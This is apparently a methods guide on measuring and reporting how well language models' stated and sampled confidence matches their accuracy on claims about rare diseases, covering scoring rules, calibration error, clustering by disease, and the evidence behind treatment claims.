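Entropy is not a probability, so it can't be used directly in a calibration test. The evaluator can instead use the share of the largest group (70% here), or use cases with known answers to measure how often the model is right at each level of entropy.

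The grouping can also go wrong. A second language model can judge whether two answers mean the same thing, or software can look both up in a catalog of disease names. Disease B in the example is also called hereditary sensory and autonomic neuropathy type IV. If the software merged types III and IV, the largest group would grow to 90%, overstating the model's confidence.

### Errors that the model repeats

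Repeated sampling measures how much the answers vary, which is only indirectly related to whether they are right. If a model has learned to associate a set of findings with the wrong disease, it may name that disease every time. The semantic entropy is then zero, as it would be if the model always gave the right answer.

Repeated samples can all agree on a wrong diagnosis even if the model doesn't give it every time. If a model gives the same wrong diagnosis 95% of the time, all ten samples will agree on it in about 60% of trials. A hundred samples would reveal the occasional alternative, but they would still show the model's strong preference for the wrong answer.

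Jiang and colleagues drew ten answers per patient from a small model for 600 patients. For 88% of the patients, the model's two most probable answers matched word for word. Only 17% of its diagnoses were right, so the repeated diagnosis was wrong for at least about 70% of patients. Two matching answers out of ten is weak agreement, and the researchers weren't testing semantic entropy, but the result shows how readily a model can repeat a mistake about a rare disease.

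### Agreement among different models

Asking several different models can expose an error that one model always makes, if the others don't share it. The evaluator groups the answers by meaning, as before, and the confidence value is the share of models that chose the same disease. This requires access to several models and adds the cost of running each one.

Models disagree widely about rare diseases. In *RareLens*, a panel of models produced an average of 26.7 different diagnoses per patient from the information available at a first visit. Any two models' lists of five diagnoses typically had only one or two in common. If full agreement is this uncommon, it could be informative when it occurs. *RareLens* instead used the disagreement to train a system that combines the models' answers into a better one. This system worked better than taking the average or the most common answer, which suggests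 a simple vote among models discards useful information.

Different models can still make the same error, so a program that works differently may be a better check. Jiang and colleagues checked whether each language model agreed with their phenotype-matching program. On ultra-rare diseases, this agreement predicted whether the language model was right, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.92 for four small models and about 0.76 for two larger DeepSeek models. The AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. However, the program needs the patient's findings in standard terms and can't check claims about treatment or prognosis.

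### A classifier trained on the model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A researcher can record the activations for a large set of questions, mark each of the model's answers as right or wrong, and train a small classifier to predict the mark from the activations. For a new question, the classifier takes the activations as input and returns a probability that the model's answer is right.

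Once trained, the classifier adds very little computation. But the researcher needs enough questions with reliable reference answers, as well as the model's weights, which the companies behind most leading commercial models don't release. The same technique can also predict how strong the evidence for a claim is, which is separate from whether the claim is right.

If most of the right answers in its training data concern common diseases, the classifier may also learn to recognize common diseases rather than right answers, and it can still score well. This is another reason to test each level of rarity separately and to include diseases absent from the training data.

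Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, trained a simpler predictor that doesn't need activations. It uses the reasoning that two of the tested models write out before they answer. They counted the tokens, self-directed questions, and uses of "Wait" in this reasoning, and fitted a linear formula to these counts on 40% of the test questions. On the remaining 60%, the formula predicted which answers were right almost as well as semantic entropy did. The formula needs only one answer per question, but the provider has to show the full reasoning.

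### Comparisons on medical questions

On medical exam questions, token probabilities have separated right from wrong answers much better than the confidence percentages that models state. Bentegeac and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on 2,522 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. All nine usually stated a confidence of 90% or more. The AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated percentages (0.52 to 0.68 in the paper's abstract) and from 0.70 to 0.87 for token probabilities. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was 0.58 with stated percentages, barely better than guessing, and 0.84 with token probabilities.

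The token probabilities were still too high, especially in the smaller models. They were also less informative on questions from mainland China's exam, where their AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. This may be because these small models knew less about the material. If so, the same could happen with rare diseases.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, looked only at stated confidence. They took 655 exam questions from five specialties, had GPT-4 reword each one twice, and put all 1,965 versions to 12 models, which had to divide 100% among the four options. They report that average confidence differed, in either direction, by only 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points between right and wrong answers. According to their results table, four models were slightly more confident when wrong.

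The weaker models in that study also tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time with an average confidence of about 76%, while GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with an average of 63%. GPT-4o's average confidence was much lower than the 90% or more that it typically stated in the study by Bentegeac and colleagues. Both the questions and the prompts differed, and having to divide 100% among four options probably led GPT-4o to assign some confidence to the alternatives.

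Testoni and Calixto added repeated sampling to the comparison. They tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties, taking ten answers per question. They shuffled the options each time so that a habit of choosing the first option would not look like agreement. Semantic entropy had the best combination of calibration and discrimination, ahead of token probabilities and stated percentages. They note that earlier medical research, on now-outdated models, also found agreement among samples to be the best signal.

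Semantic entropy worked well even in small models, although the smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, had some of the worst calibration despite having the best discrimination. In obstetrics and gynecology, it answered only about half the questions correctly, yet its entropy separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other model's did. Semantic entropy can therefore help identify wrong answers even when a model's accuracy is poor.

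Boie and colleagues tested newer models on 2,000 questions from Indian medical exams, 100 from each of 20 specialties. The calibration errors of their stated percentages were fairly small:

| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
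| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

These results are less reassuring than they look. A model that is right 90% of the time could get a low calibration error by stating 90% confidence for every answer, just as the imaginary model A states 50%, but this would not help anyone spot its wrong answers. The average calibration error also varied from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, although some of that variation is probably chance because each specialty had only 100 questions.

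All four studies used multiple-choice questions, which list the right answer among the options. For a patient with an undiagnosed rare disease, the model has to name the disease itself, and it may never produce the right name.

### Why stated confidence clusters near the top

Models tend to use only a few high percentages as confidence values. For *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected ten answers to each of a large set of math questions from three small reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a confidence below 50%, and high values were the most common even among the wrong answers.

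The pattern can survive training that rewards good calibration. The model answers questions, states its confidence, and receives a higher reward when its confidence matches whether the answer is correct. It learns only from the values it tries, so if it almost never states 20%, it rarely learns when 20% would have earned a higher reward. Wang and colleagues proved that the training signal for each value shrinks in proportion as the model uses that value less often. When they trained Qwen3-8B this way, its calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not improve. Its accuracy was 39% lower on the harder of two math tests than on the easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10% lower.

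If a model's confidence varies too little with difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and may be too low on easy ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models were overconfident on difficult logic puzzles but underconfident on easy science and reading questions. Across the study's question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time.

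To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers had models guess the age at death of a person of a given sex who had already reached a given age. Each model also gave the probability that its guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. Official life tables supply the actual probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models gave a probability of 34% on average, but the actual probability was just under 10%.

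The five reasoning models did much better on this task, with an average calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. They also used round numbers less often. However, a model can work out a probability from the widely published life tables, but it has no comparable table for most rare diseases.

### How recent models compare

ConfidenceBench (ffrench-Constant and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark of 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, particular words in well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Each of the 15 models answered every question three times. The main measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. The table shows seven of the models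 and a human volunteer.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
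| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

The best models roughly matched the volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest. It stated a confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100% for nearly every answer. Clustering near the top is common, but Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole scale, and its answers were right more often at higher percentages.

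Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at the low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at the high setting (0.121).

ConfidenceBench's questions are not medical, and its results differ from those on medical questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error in the medical test by Boie and colleagues, just ahead of GPT-5. On ConfidenceBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5's error was nearly twice as large as in the medical test, while GPT-5's hardly changed. ConfidenceBench doesn't cover models released since July 2026, so anyone using one for rare diseases would need to measure its calibration themselves.

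### Stated confidence on ultra-rare diseases

The most direct evidence on ultra-rare diseases comes from Jiang and colleagues, who report stated confidence for four small models. The AUROC of that confidence was 0.90 for Qwen-32B, 0.78 for Qwen2.5-14B, 0.57 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.51 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the two larger models were much better at ranking their correct answers above their incorrect ones.

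Qwen-32B's calibration error was 0.42 on less-rare diseases and 0.73 on ultra-rare ones. If nearly all of this error was overconfidence, the model's average stated confidence was around 80% in both groups, while its accuracy fell from about 41% to 4%. Michael and colleagues found a less extreme version of this pattern on hard questions.

Token probabilities did well on exam questions but poorly here. For Qwen-32B, their AUROC was 0.79 on less-rare diseases but 0.36 on ultra-rare ones. A value below 0.5 means that wrong diagnoses tended to have higher probabilities than right ones. Someone who had tested the method only on less-rare diseases would therefore have tended to trust the wrong diagnoses for ultra-rare ones.

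These figures are based on few correct diagnoses of ultra-rare diseases. Qwen-32B, with an accuracy of about 4% on roughly 900 patients, made only about 40, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B made about 16. The reversal for Qwen-32B is still hard to explain by chance, since the whole confidence interval lay below 0.5. But this result is for one model, and others may differ.

Clustering also made it hard to select a model's most confident diagnoses, because the small models' stated confidence took only 5 to 14 different values. The most confident tenth of Qwen-32B's diagnoses would have covered about 90 patients, but 140 patients shared the top value. With Llama-3.1-8B, so many patients had the same value that the smallest group containing the top tenth included 92% of all patients.

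The larger DeepSeek-V4 models gave more useful percentages. Their overall accuracy on ultra-rare diseases was 16% to 22%, but the most confident tenth of their diagnoses was right about 69% to 79% of the time. This is the most favorable estimate because the researchers resolved ties in the models' favor; resolving them at random would lower it. Even so, a larger model's stated confidence can help indicate whether its diagnosis of an ultra-rare disease is correct, at least when the patient's findings are tidy and complete.

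### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what access the evaluator has and how many answers per question they can afford.

| Access | Method to try first | Answers per question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chat window | Stated percentage, requested in a new message | 1, plus a rating | Few distinct values, usually too high |
| A programming interface without token probabilities | Semantic entropy | About 10 | Misses errors that the model repeats |
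| Token probabilities | Probability of the answer letter, or P(True) for free text | 1, plus a rating for P(True) | May favor wrong answers on ultra-rare diseases |
| Several models | Share of models that agree | 1 per model | Models can share errors |
| The patient's findings in standard terms | Agreement with a phenotype-matching program | 1 | Works only for diagnosis |
| Full reasoning text and labeled answers | Formula based on length, questions and "Wait" | 1 | Tested on only two models |
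| Model weights and labeled answers | Classifier trained on activations | 1 | May recognize common diseases instead of right answers |

An evaluator with a small budget should start with the stated percentage, since it takes little computation and a large recent model may rank its answers reasonably well. If there are only a few hundred questions, the evaluator can usually afford ten samples for each, and semantic entropy is then worth adding. A hospital that runs its own model can also record token probabilities with almost no extra computation, but it should check that answers with higher probabilities are more often right for ultra-rare diseases.

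If the budget allows a second signal, it should fail for different reasons than the first. Semantic entropy and token probabilities both come from the same model, so both can be misleading when the model has firmly learned a wrong association. For diagnoses, a phenotype-matching program is a better second signal. No such program exists for claims about treatment or prognosis, but the evaluator can compare the answer with a different model's answer or, better, with a published source.

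Patients who use a chatbot see only its wording or a stated percentage. An evaluation of whether they can trust what they see has to test that output, even when a hidden signal such as semantic entropy would be more accurate. The test should use the same prompt and model version as the chatbot, because changing either can shift the stated confidence.

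## Scoring calibration when cases are few

Once every claim has a confidence and a grade of right or wrong, the evaluator measures how well the two agree, usually with the Brier score or expected calibration error. The two scores measure different things, and both are easy to misread when a test covers only a few dozen rare diseases.

### The Brier score and calibration error

Let *pᵢ* be the confidence in claim *i*, written as a fraction, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average squared difference over all *n* claims:

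Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a right claim at 90% confidence contributes 0.01 and a wrong one contributes 0.81. A model that always states 50% confidence scores 0.25.

A model can't expect to improve its Brier score by misreporting its confidence. Suppose a claim has probability *q* of being right and the model states *p*. The expected score is

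*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Only the first term depends on the stated probability *p*, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If *q* is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating either 50% or 90% gives 0.25. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues made the Brier score their main measure for this reason.

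The second term, *q*(1 − *q*), can give an inaccurate model a good score. A model that is right about 4% of the time and always states 4% scores 0.038, while one that is right 40% of the time and always states 40% scores 0.240. Both are calibrated, but the first gets the better (lower) score because it is almost always wrong and states a low confidence. A report therefore has to give the model's accuracy next to its Brier score. It also helps to include the score the model would have got by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every claim.

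To calculate expected calibration error, the evaluator sorts the claims into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin *k*, the evaluator takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, ignoring its sign, and weights it by the bin's share of the claims:

Expected calibration error = Σ (*nₖ*/*n*) × |*confidenceₖ* − *accuracyₖ*|

This rewards agreement within each bin and nothing else. Model A, the imaginary model that gave every claim 50%, would have an error of zero. *Calibration error can therefore fall when a model discards useful information.*

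Calibration error also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Both ffrench-Constant et al. and Michael et al. therefore report a signed gap as well, calculated as average confidence minus accuracy. A positive gap means overconfidence.

### A worked example with two groups

Suppose a model makes 100 claims about common diseases and 100 about ultra-rare ones, all with 90% stated confidence. It gets 88 of the common-disease claims right and 40 of the ultra-rare ones. Its developer notices that the pooled accuracy is 64% and lowers every stated confidence to that figure.

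| Claims | Accuracy | Brier score at 90% | Signed gap at 90% | Brier score at 64% | Signed gap at 64% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common diseases | 88% | 0.106 | +2 points | 0.163 | −24 points |
| Ultra-rare diseases | 40% | 0.490 | +50 points | 0.298 | +24 points |
| All 200 | 64% | 0.298 | +26 points | 0.230 | 0 |

When the model stated 90% confidence in its claims about ultra-rare diseases, it scored 0.490. It would have scored 0.240 even if it had stated 40%, the share of those claims that were correct. The other 0.250 is the penalty for being 50 points too confident.

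Lowering every confidence to 64% reduces the overall calibration error to zero, even though confidence is then 24 points too low on common diseases and 24 points too high on ultra-rare ones. The two errors cancel because all 200 claims fall into the same bin. The pooled Brier score improves from 0.298 to 0.230, although the score for common diseases gets worse.

Stating 88% for common diseases and 40% for ultra-rare ones would have been a better correction. The calibration error would again have been zero, but the Brier score would have fallen to 0.173, which distinguishes this correction from the bad one. But a single pooled figure can't show which patients get misleading percentages, so evaluators should report both scores separately for each level of rarity.

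Computer scientists have a stricter standard, *multicalibration*, which requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a list. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) notes that the groups may overlap, which makes the standard harder to meet. For example, a claim about treating an ultra-rare disease belongs to both the ultra-rare group and the treatment group. The standard doesn't cover groups missing from the list. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) describes a way to search for these, using a language model's numerical representations of the questions to find regions of over- and underconfidence. However, added groups tend to contain fewer claims, so a small test can support only a short list.

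### What 100 claims can show

The model in the example got 40 of 100 claims about ultra-rare diseases right, but its accuracy on all such claims could be higher or lower. If the claims are independent, a 95% confidence interval for that accuracy runs from 31% to 50%.

Statistical software can calculate the Wilson interval for a model's accuracy from two counts, the number of correct answers and the number of questions. The more familiar formula, based on the bell curve, does worse in small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the familiar "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when a model gets nothing right, because the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. This can easily happen with rare diseases.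 In one German collection, the phenotype-matching program of Jiang and colleagues got none of 27 patients with ultra-rare diseases right. The Wilson interval for that result is 0% to 12%.

Claims about the same disease are usually not independent. A model that has read little about a disease will tend to get several questions about it wrong. The standard adjustment is the design effect, where *m* is the average number of claims per disease and *ρ* is the correlation between claims about the same disease:

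Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

If the 100 claims concern only 20 diseases, then *m* is 5. With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, and the claims carry about as much information as 45 independent ones (100/2.2). The interval widens to 27% to 54%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cautions that putting this reduced number into the usual formula gives only a rough approximation.

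Even the wider interval is far below 90%, so the model in the example is clearly overconfident. But the test can't show whether the model's accuracy is nearer 30% or 50%.

Adding questions about the same diseases helps little. With the same correlation, 1,000 claims about the 20 diseases would be only as informative as 64 independent claims, and adding more claims about those diseases could never raise that figure above 67. Spreading the original 100 claims over 50 diseases would make them as informative as 77 independent claims. An evaluator with a limited budget for grading should therefore add diseases before adding questions about each one.

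A correlation of 0.3 may be too low for diagnoses, since Jiang and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.55 between patients with the same disease. By that estimate, their roughly 940 patients with ultra-rare diseases provided as much information as 322 independent patients, or 268 by a second method. The correlation between factual claims about one disease could be higher or lower, so evaluators should estimate it from their own data.

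Ten answers to the same question are not ten independent claims, so Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging them and treating each question as one observation. Variation between runs can't replace a confidence interval, because it doesn't reflect the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on ConfidenceBench had a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points across three runs of the same 200 questions, but a different set of 200 questions could easily have changed its accuracy by three points.

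### Resampling by disease

The design effect works for a simple percentage when each disease has a similar number of claims. For other scores, or for uneven data, the evaluator can use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test results. The important detail is to draw whole diseases, because drawing single claims would treat them as independent. For a test with 20 diseases, the steps are:

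1. Draw 20 diseases at random from the list, allowing repeats. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take every claim about each drawn disease, counting the claims twice if the disease was drawn twice.
3. Recalculate the score.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*evalci* (2026), a free software library, includes this kind of resampling.

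Jiang and colleagues' program was right for about 24% of 4,780 patients with ultra-rare diseases. Treating the patients as independent would give an interval of about 23% to 26%, but the researchers allowed for clustering by disease and got 17% to 33%, roughly what 110 independent patients would give. The result depended heavily on a few diseases, because the patients had only 291 diseases among them and the most frequent one accounted for nearly a tenth of the patients.

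Miller found smaller but still large effects in general tests. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. He advises reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions, such as "100 claims, 20 diseases" for a rare-disease test.

Resampling by disease can understate the uncertainty when there are few diseases. *GYROval* (2026) cites a common rule that standard corrections for clustering need about 50 groups and tend to understate the uncertainty with fewer. Bowyer and colleagues similarly found that ordinary bootstrap intervals were too narrow in small tests. In their simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own accuracy produced reliable intervals. With 20 diseases, an evaluator should use such a model or treat the bootstrap interval as the minimum uncertainty.

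An evaluator can use the same method to compare two models. Since both answered the same questions, the evaluator should subtract one model's score from the other's on each claim, then resample the differences by disease. This usually gives a narrower interval than comparing two separate results, because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other.

### Unstable confidence bins

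Estimating calibration error takes more data than estimating accuracy, because it requires a separate accuracy estimate for each confidence bin. Suppose a model makes ten claims with 80% confidence and six are right. The 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy at that confidence level runs from 31% to 83%, so 80% could well be correct even though the observed accuracy is 20 points lower.

These chance gaps don't cancel out, because the formula ignores their sign. As *V-ECE* (2026) notes, even a perfectly calibrated model will have a calibration error above zero. If claims are spread evenly over ten bins, such a model's error will average about 0.10 with 100 claims and about 0.03 with 1,000. An error of 0.10 on 100 claims may therefore be due to chance alone, and an ultra-rare group will tend to look worse than a common group simply because it has fewer claims.

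Resampling by disease doesn't remove this upward bias in the calibration error, but a simulation can show how large it is. The evaluator keeps the model's stated confidences, randomly marks each claim right or wrong so that its chance of being right equals its stated confidence, and calculates the calibration error. Repeating this many times shows what errors a perfectly calibrated model would get on a test of that size. If the real claims are correlated within diseases, the simulated ones should be too.

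The choice of bins also matters because models often give the same few round numbers, so many claims can fall exactly on a boundary. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's calibration error on a general knowledge test changed by up to about 13% when the number of bins rose from 10 to 20. Most of its answers had a confidence of 90%, 95% or 100%. Michael and colleagues put answers at exactly 100% in their own bin to keep claims of certainty separate from those at 90% and 95%.

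*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead uses bins with equal numbers of answers, which avoids nearly empty ones. Equal bins are difficult to form when many claims share the same percentage. If a model uses only a handful of percentages, the simplest solution is to give each its own bin and print the counts, such as "90%: 36 of 80 right".

Smoothing methods avoid bins by drawing a continuous curve through the results, but they can change the measured calibration error. On ConfidenceBench, switching from ten bins to smoothing raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error from 0.086 to 0.115 and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's from 0.069 to 0.059. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate one common form of calibration error without assumptions about the data. The Brier score needs no bins, which is another reason to report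 it.

Medical statisticians have studied the same problem in programs that predict patients' outcomes. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* shows 100 simulated calibration curves for a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will get worse. Each curve comes from 100 patients, and the curves scatter widely although the model is perfectly calibrated. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends testing such models on at least 100 patients who had the predicted outcome, and ideally 200.

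If right answers are less common than wrong ones, the equivalent for a language model would be at least 100 right answers. A model with 40% accuracy would need about 250 claims to reach that number, and one with 4% accuracy would need about 2,500. This is only a loose guide, since it comes from a different kind of model and doesn't allow for clustering by disease.

### Averaging per claim and per disease

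A few frequent diseases can distort calibration scores, just as they can dominate average accuracy in the earlier comparison by rarity. Suppose that one well-known disease accounts for 24 of the 100 ultra-rare claims and the model gets 21 of those right. The other 19 diseases have four claims each, and the model gets one of the four right for each disease. Its accuracy is 40% averaged over claims but 28% averaged over diseases. If it always states 90% confidence, it is 50 points too confident by the first measure and 62 by the second.

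Averaging over diseases instead of patients can reverse a comparison. Jiang and colleagues' program was more accurate on less-rare diseases than on ultra-rare ones when they averaged over patients (31% and 26%), but less accurate when they averaged over diseases (13% and 23%).

Averaging over diseases adds noise, because a disease with one claim counts as much as a disease with 24. The evaluator can calculate a per-disease Brier score by averaging within each disease and then across diseases. This doesn't work for calibration error, because with four claims per disease, nearly all of each disease's error would be due to chance, and the average would be far too high. The evaluator should instead put all the claims into shared bins and weight each claim by one divided by the number of claims about its disease.

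### Scoring hedging words

To score "probably" or "possibly", the evaluator has to decide what number each word stands for, and should do so before seeing which claims are right. Official scales are one source of these numbers, but they differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several. "Likely" means 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% to NATO.

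If a calibration score is meant to show whether patients will be misled, the numbers assigned to words like "likely" should reflect what readers take them to mean. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found 24 studies that had asked people to put numbers on such words. On average, people took "very likely" to mean 84% and "rare" to mean 10%, but their answers varied widely.

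A chatbot's measured calibration can depend on whether a language model or people convert its words into probabilities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the probabilities that 19 models gave for 11 expressions with a summary of 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but mostly gave higher probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. If 40% of the claims that a chatbot calls "possible" are true, the chatbot is overconfident by 11 percentage points on the models' scale and underconfident by three on the human scale.

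A scoring model's own beliefs can also affect how it converts phrases to numbers. Petridis and colleagues cite an experiment by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same phrase a higher number when it was attached to a statement they believed. A scoring model might therefore read "probably" as 80% in a true sentence and 60% in a false one, which would make the chatbot look better at distinguishing true claims from false ones than it is. Replacing the medical content with a placeholder ("It is probably disease X") should reduce this problem.

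Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, used confidence ratings by online workers to train a small program that converts whole sentences into confidence scores. Its typical error was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 14 for GPT-5 with a simple prompt. But the researchers discarded about three-quarters of the ratings, mostly because they were far from the average, so real readers probably disagree more than the test sentences suggest. Only 64 of the roughly 1,600 test sentences expressed high confidence, although chatbots usually word their answers that way.

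*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) treats each phrase as a spread of probabilities instead of a single number. A simpler alternative is to calculate the scores twice, once with the low end of each phrase's range and once with the high end. The evaluator should also report the raw counts for each phrase, such as "likely: 24 of 40 right". Statements with no hedge need their own count too, since readers will probably take them as close to certain.

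Scoring also needs a rule for refusals. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would inflate the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. Tao and colleagues left refusals out of the calibration error but counted them as zero confidence for the AUROC. An open question about a diagnosis has no natural guessing rate, so the clearest approach is to report the number of refusals at each level of rarity and score the remaining answers.

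### Scoring long answers

As with the chatbot answers about MOGAD, the evaluator must first split a long answer into claims. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) requires each claim to state one fact, be checkable, and make sense on its own.

Suppose an answer names atypical hemolytic uremic syndrome as the diagnosis and adds that "it damages small blood vessels". The second claim has to be rewritten as "Atypical hemolytic uremic syndrome damages small blood vessels" to make sense alone. The rewritten claim is true even if the patient has a different disease.

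Easy background facts can make a model look better than it is. An answer with nine correct textbook facts and one wrong treatment is 90% accurate, although the treatment may be the only part the patient acts on. The evaluator should therefore score diagnoses, treatments, prognoses and background facts separately. Averaging scores within each answer before averaging across answers prevents the longest answers from dominating. Important omissions need a separate check because neither step penalizes them.

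A model can have a high AUROC across many answers even if its confidence doesn't help readers find the errors within any one of them. Suppose a model expresses high confidence in everything it writes about common diseases and low confidence in everything about ultra-rare ones. If the evaluator pools all the claims, the AUROC may be high, because most of the wrong claims come from the low-confidence answers. But a parent reading one answer about an ultra-rare disease can't tell which sentence to doubt. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) therefore distinguishes a pooled AUROC from one that compares only claims within the same answer.

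One study tested more than 50 models on tasks with exactly one correct long answer, such as multiplying matrices. Confidence often failed to distinguish correct single items from incorrect ones, even when it worked better for whole lines. Mistakes early in an answer also made later mistakes more likely. The tasks weren't medical, but this link between mistakes is a reason not to treat the claims in one answer as independent. Resampling by disease accounts for the link because it keeps all the claims in an answer about one disease together.

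Amit and colleagues chose such artificial tasks because splitting ordinary text and grading it with another language model introduces errors that can distort the scores. For medical answers, two people should split and grade a sample by hand so the evaluator can estimate how often the software is wrong.

Some claims about very rare diseases will be impossible to check. Dropping them without comment could remove the claims the model invented. If 54 claims are right, 36 are wrong and 10 can't be checked, the evaluator can report that accuracy is between 54% and 64%, depending on how many of the ten are true.

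### A minimum reporting list

A report on a model's calibration for rare diseases should include at least the following:

- the exact model version, the prompt, the date, and how the evaluator obtained the confidence values
- the number of claims, diseases and right answers at each level of rarity, and the share of claims from the most frequent disease
- accuracy, average confidence and the signed gap between them at each level of rarity
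- the Brier score at each level, next to the score for always stating the average accuracy
- calibration error at each level, with the bins used and the error that a perfectly calibrated model would get on a test of that size
- the AUROC at each level, and within answers if the answers are long
- 95% intervals that allow for several claims about one disease, and the method used to calculate them
- results averaged both per claim and per disease
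- the number of refusals and uncheckable claims, and how the evaluator scored them
- for hedging words, the number assigned to each phrase and how often claims with that phrase were right
- for long answers, the rules for splitting them into claims, and how often two graders agreed

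## Testing whether confidence follows the strength of the evidence

To score calibration, an evaluator has to know which claims are right. For many rare disease treatments, no study is good enough to show whether they work. The evaluator can still check whether the model is more confident in claims with better evidence.

### True claims with weak evidence

Suppose published reports describe three patients with an ultra-rare disease who stopped having relapses after taking a drug. The drug may well prevent relapses, but a model should state this with less confidence than the same claim about a drug that has passed a large trial, because the three patients might have improved anyway. If the model gives both claims 90%, a reader can't tell which one rests on a trial, even if both are true.

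Good average calibration can hide a mismatch between a model's confidence and the strength of the evidence, just as it can hide overconfidence about rare diseases. If a model is underconfident in claims based on trials and overconfident in claims based on case reports, the two errors can cancel out in the average.

Strong evidence can also support a claim that turns out to be false. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) used a list of 395 once-standard medical practices that randomized trials later overturned. A confident answer about one of these practices would have been reasonable before the trial that overturned it.

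According to *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), a qualification can correct an overstatement but can also introduce a doubt that isn't in the source. A test therefore has to count needless hedges on well-supported claims as well as firm statements of weak ones.

### Grading a rare-disease treatment with GRADE

Medical researchers often rate evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. A grade covers all the evidence about one effect of a treatment, not a single paper. *Impact of clinical decision support systems (cdss) on clinical outcomes* (2025), a plan for a systematic review, outlines the usual steps. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies starts lower. Raters then lower the grade if the studies have a high risk of bias, report conflicting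 results, address a slightly different question, or give an imprecise estimate.

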